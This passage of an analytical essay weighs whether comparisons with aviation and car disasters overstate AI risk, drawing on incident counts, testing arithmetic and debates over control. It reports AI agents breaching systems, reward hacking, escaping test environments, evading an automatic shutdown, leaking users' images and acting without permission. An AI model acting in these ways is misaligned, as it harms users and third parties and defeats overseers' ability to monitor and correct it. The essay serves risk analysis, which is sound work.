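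People can also lower *q*. Carlsmith wants to prevent any single AI system from gaining enough power to take over the world. The commenter from the AI Futures Project suggests adding layers of monitoring, so that people could recover even if a model is badly aligned. Developers could also make their tests more realistic, so that the critical attempt holds fewer surprises.

The early failures in the last example are also chances to learn. If developers learned enough from the first 100 to have only 10 later failures instead of 100, the overall chance of an irrecoverable failure would fall from 64% to about 10%. Christiano and Marks are more hopeful than Yudkowsky that developers can do something like this. Developers might have to learn quickly, since OpenAI had only about six weeks between the warning in May and the attack on Hugging Face.

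## Do the differences make the comparison overstate AI risk?

AI also has advantages over aircraft and cars. If these are large enough, comparing AI to past engineering disasters overstates its risk. The most obvious advantage is faster repair. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours.

### A faulty model is easy to replace

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, even when they had bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. An aircraft maker that finds a faulty part, by contrast, has to send replacements to airlines around the world, and mechanics have to fit them one aircraft at a time.

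Developers can also change how a model behaves by rewriting its instructions or training it further. Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that people could therefore make cooperative copies of a model to help them stop one that had turned against them.

But before anyone can replace a faulty model, somebody has to notice the fault and decide to act. If that takes 60 days and the repair takes 30, an instant repair would cut the total by only a third. With AI, noticing is often the slow part. Anthropic took seven months to find one of its models' break-ins. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that its agents had breached a health-statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*.

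Attempts to shut down a model can also fail. When an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026, the company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. That is still far faster than a car recall, but an agent can do a lot in that time, and stopping it doesn't undo its actions. OpenAI also found 53 cases in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on public websites, and withdrawing the model would not have removed the images.

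Being able to replace a model easily therefore helps most with faults like flattery, which users notice quickly and which do their damage slowly. It helps much less if the fault stays hidden or does its damage immediately, and hardly at all if the developer has published the model's parameters.

### Testing is cheap, and developers can look inside

A developer can test a model far more often than Boeing can test an aircraft. If each run takes a minute and costs 10 cents, a thousand copies working in parallel can complete three million runs in about two days, for $300,000. That many runs without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

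Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose go further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes several of their reasons before disputing them:

- Researchers control everything the AI sees during a test.
- They can reset its memory and repeat the test exactly, which a psychologist can't do with a person.
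- They can read every parameter and adjust it to make a bad behaviour less likely.

Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, even once AI becomes more capable than people. Belrose adds in a comment that developers can cut an AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself in plain language or restore an earlier version.

Byrnes objects that reading the parameters is not the same as understanding them. If an aircraft tended to pitch left when air pressure was unusually low, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly. But explaining why a language model wrote "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, guesses that researchers will need less than ten years to develop good methods for answering such questions.

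Pope says this objection doesn't address the argument. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, he writes that the argument depends on developers being able to adjust the model's parameters directly, which they can do without knowing what each one means. It has almost nothing to do, he says, with understanding the model's internal workings.

However, direct adjustment only removes behaviour that the developer's scoring penalises. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks worries that a model rewarded for work that looks good to its graders may learn to hide errors from them. OpenAI could adjust every parameter of the research model that attacked Hugging Face, but the model's training had rewarded cheating.

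That attack also weakens the point about resetting memory, because the agents left messages for one another on a message board, and resetting one agent would not have erased what it had written there. Byrnes raises a related problem with AI that keeps learning while people use it. Once it has read the morning newspaper, it is no longer quite the system that researchers tested. Sotala replies that reading a newspaper rarely changes a person much. Byrnes accepts this, but thinks the better question is whether a person's values can change over several years. Belrose would test for this problem by letting the AI learn in various environments and watching what happens.

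Being able to run many tests quickly helps most when the jobs are short. If each job takes a day instead of a minute, the three million runs would keep the same thousand copies busy for more than eight years. Companies increasingly want agents for long jobs, which makes AI testing more like aircraft testing.

Even so, Pope and Belrose identify real advantages. Byrnes finds many of their optimistic claims plausible for AI trained like the language models of 2023, but he also finds many pessimistic claims plausible. He is more worried that somebody will build a different kind of AI and assume the same reassurance applies, or that some developers won't use an easy solution even when one exists.

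### Disasters are chosen because they happened

Barkett and colleagues studied only projects that failed, which makes it hard to tell how much the pressure contributed.

Suppose an industry launches 1,000 products and 10 of them end in disaster. A historian studies the 10 and finds that the companies had rushed them all. If the companies rushed 900 of the 1,000 launches, there was a 35% chance of finding this even if rushing made no difference. To learn whether rushing made a difference, the historian would have to study the successful launches too.

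The whole record of commercial flying looks very different from the disasters. In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT published estimates of a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight anywhere in the world:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
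| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

So the risk fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century. Fatal accidents also became rarer, falling from 0.29 per million flights in 2012–2016 to 0.18 in 2021–2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. The 2025 rate was above the recent average, at 0.21 per million, with eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights and 394 deaths on board. Two of the eight, including the collision near Washington, caused more than three-quarters of those deaths.

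Airlines and manufacturers competed throughout this period. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, which greatly increased competition between its airlines, and flying continued to get safer. But the government kept its safety rules, so this shows only that competition is compatible with safety under strong regulation.

Aviation is also a selected case, because people cite it as the great success of safety engineering. American roads also became safer while carmakers competed, with deaths falling from about 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. But we can't derive a failure rate for frontier AI from either industry, or from the disasters. The selection of cases is a good objection to the claim that competition usually ends in disaster, but a weak objection to the claim that it sometimes does.

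### Most AI failures have done limited harm

No known failure of a frontier model has killed as many people as an airliner crash. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious incidents of 2026, exposed a limited amount of private data.

There are several counts of AI incidents, and each measures something different:

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 | Publicly reported harm or near-harm from any kind of AI |
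| OECD | 435 in the peak month at the start of 2026 | Incidents that its monitoring project identifies |
| Loss of Control Observatory | More than 300 in July 2026 | Users' reports of models deceiving them or ignoring instructions |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Tens of thousands under review in September 2026 | Problematic actions in testing and real use |

The first two rows come from Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). By September 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,697, in which a Californian police officer used licence-plate cameras to track a woman. The database's third entry is the 737 MAX crashes. Many entries are therefore weak evidence about frontier models. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* attributes 179 of the 346 incidents in an earlier count for 2025 to deepfakes,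 in which somebody uses AI to imitate a real person. Only 37 involved violent or unsafe content, though some of those were linked to deaths.

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for the behaviour that worries AI safety researchers most. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory counted almost twice as many incidents in July as in June. But the Hugging Face attack became public in July, which may have made people more willing to report strange behaviour. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* explains that the observatory relies largely on posts on the social network X, mostly by programmers. The observatory had counted more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of which did no serious harm. In one, an AI agent trying to get a man in Australia into a gym class removed somebody else from the waiting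 list without asking him. The agent apologised but could not put the person back.

The companies' own figure of tens of thousands of security incidents comes from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios. Most of these incidents had caused no known harm, and many came from tests that encouraged bad behaviour. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* points out that developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate can produce tens of thousands of incidents. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 20,000 incidents would take about 1.3 million runs.

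The record shows that models sometimes deceive people and break rules in ordinary use as well as in laboratories, and it can reveal which safeguards fail. But the number of small incidents is a poor guide to how often a large one will happen. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. Injury rates count accidents such as trips and cuts, so they give managers little information about hazards such as the pressure in a tank.

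The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, four years without one since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would rule out, with 95% confidence, only average rates higher than about one every 16 months. This calculation also assumes that the danger has stayed the same, but the models of 2022 could do much less than those of 2026.

### No engineering disaster has threatened humanity

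The Pinto, the Comet and the 737 MAX show that companies can leave faults uncorrected until people die, but they provide no evidence that an engineering fault could kill everyone.

The closest precedent is probably a near miss in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The engineering fault might have led to nuclear war, but the danger came from the thousands of weapons both sides had already built and aimed. An AI model would first have to acquire that kind of destructive power, or people would have to give it some.

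In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) argues that anyone making that case would also need to establish how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one could defeat humanity, and what people will do before anyone builds one. He also doubts the analogy with nuclear weapons, because they developed from explosives that were already lethal, while AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. He wrote this in December 2025, and the incidents of 2026 have made the contrast less reassuring.

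Lee thinks the weakest step in the argument for AI risk is from intelligence to power. He argues that living things, wars and elections are too complex for any mind to predict without slow experiments in the real world. His example is the first atomic bomb, which very clever scientists built while politicians remained in charge. He also argues that an AI trying to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments have, and that people could ask rival AI models for help. His point about rival models assumes they would be nearly as capable and would cooperate, but copies or close relatives of one model may share its faults.

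The history of engineering disasters can help us estimate how likely developers are to leave a serious AI fault uncorrected, but not how likely such a fault is to cause extinction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that developers leave a serious fault uncorrected. The overall risk of extinction is then 0.3% if such a fault has a 1% chance of causing it, and nearly 30% if that chance is nearly 100%. Someone who studies the disasters might raise the 30% to 60%, which would double the overall risk in both cases.

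The comparison overstates AI risk if people treat it as evidence that AI will cause human extinction. Rejecting it as evidence doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because the arguments about superintelligence don't depend on engineering disasters like the Ford Pinto. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats objections to the extinction argument as reasons to reject the claim that extinction is inevitable and to find out which steps in the argument lack evidence.

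### Will slow adoption give institutions time?

Even a dangerous technology may do little harm if people adopt it slowly and fix its problems as they go. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect this of AI, which they compare to electricity and the internet. They treat invention, product development and adoption as separate stages. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, but companies may need years to reorganise their work around the editor. Where mistakes can kill, they expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because of regulation and because organisations change slowly.

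Some evidence supports them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that hospitals often take another three to five years to widely adopt medical AI that matches doctors in research, and that experts expect self-driving cars to remain limited in 2030. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how AI agents failed to spread through offices that year as predicted. Forward Future's *Why don't people care about AI agents yet* cites a Pew finding that 60% of American adults were using language models in 2026, but argues that people are much slower to connect their accounts to an agent and let it act for them.

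Elsewhere adoption has been fast. AI coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), people who work in critical infrastructure described colleagues using unapproved AI tools. One complained that a company with five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough" for a new technology. These employers' slow procedures delayed official adoption but also left staff using AI without anyone checking it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, since people have taken up AI unusually fast but it has not yet had a clear effect on the whole economy.

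The incidents of 2026 are a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Nearly all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model that no customer, including Hugging Face, had adopted. The Australian government hadn't chosen to let OpenAI's agents into its health-statistics portal either. A hospital can protect its patients from a faulty diagnostic model by waiting to buy it, but it can't protect itself that way from an agent that somebody else runs.

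Slow adoption may also be temporary. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions. A more capable agent might remove some of the obstacles to adoption, for example by learning how a company works and connecting its old computer systems. To use the extra time that slow adoption gives them, institutions also need to know what to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor's own *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the harm from chatbots that flatter vulnerable users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not happen.

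### Why aviation's record cuts both ways

Aviation shows that an industry can become extremely safe while its firms compete. But learning how took most of a century, and Higgins reports more than 89,000 accidents and about 185,000 deaths since 1903. For instance, pilots sometimes forgot to lower the landing gear, and aircraft got a warning system only after this had caused crashes. If even a small share of serious AI failures are irrecoverable, AI developers can't safely rely on learning from so many accidents.

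Safety also still varies greatly within aviation. In 2021–2025, African airlines had 9.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, about 50 times the North Asian rate of 0.18. IATA found that investigators had completed 19% of reports on accidents in Africa as international rules require, compared with 67% in North Asia. Poorer airports and a larger share of propeller aircraft probably explain some of the gap in accidents. Still, the gap suggests that access to modern aircraft isn't enough without the institutions that keep them safe. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that safety-critical industries stay safe by keeping ways to report, challenge and correct mistakes, rather than by eliminating mistakes.

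AI failures could increase even if the industry's institutions improve, because use could grow faster than safety improves. World air traffic grew about 14-fold between 1970 and 2019, slowly enough that the falling risk per passenger more than offset the growth. If AI developers made each use of a model a tenth as likely to fail while use grew a hundredfold, there would be ten times as many failures.

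AI developers could in principle learn much faster than aviation did, because experience with a popular model accumulates so quickly. But they can learn from that experience only if someone examines it. The outside investigators took about a month to explain part of what happened at Hugging Face. At that pace they could study about 12 incidents a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic had tens of thousands to review.
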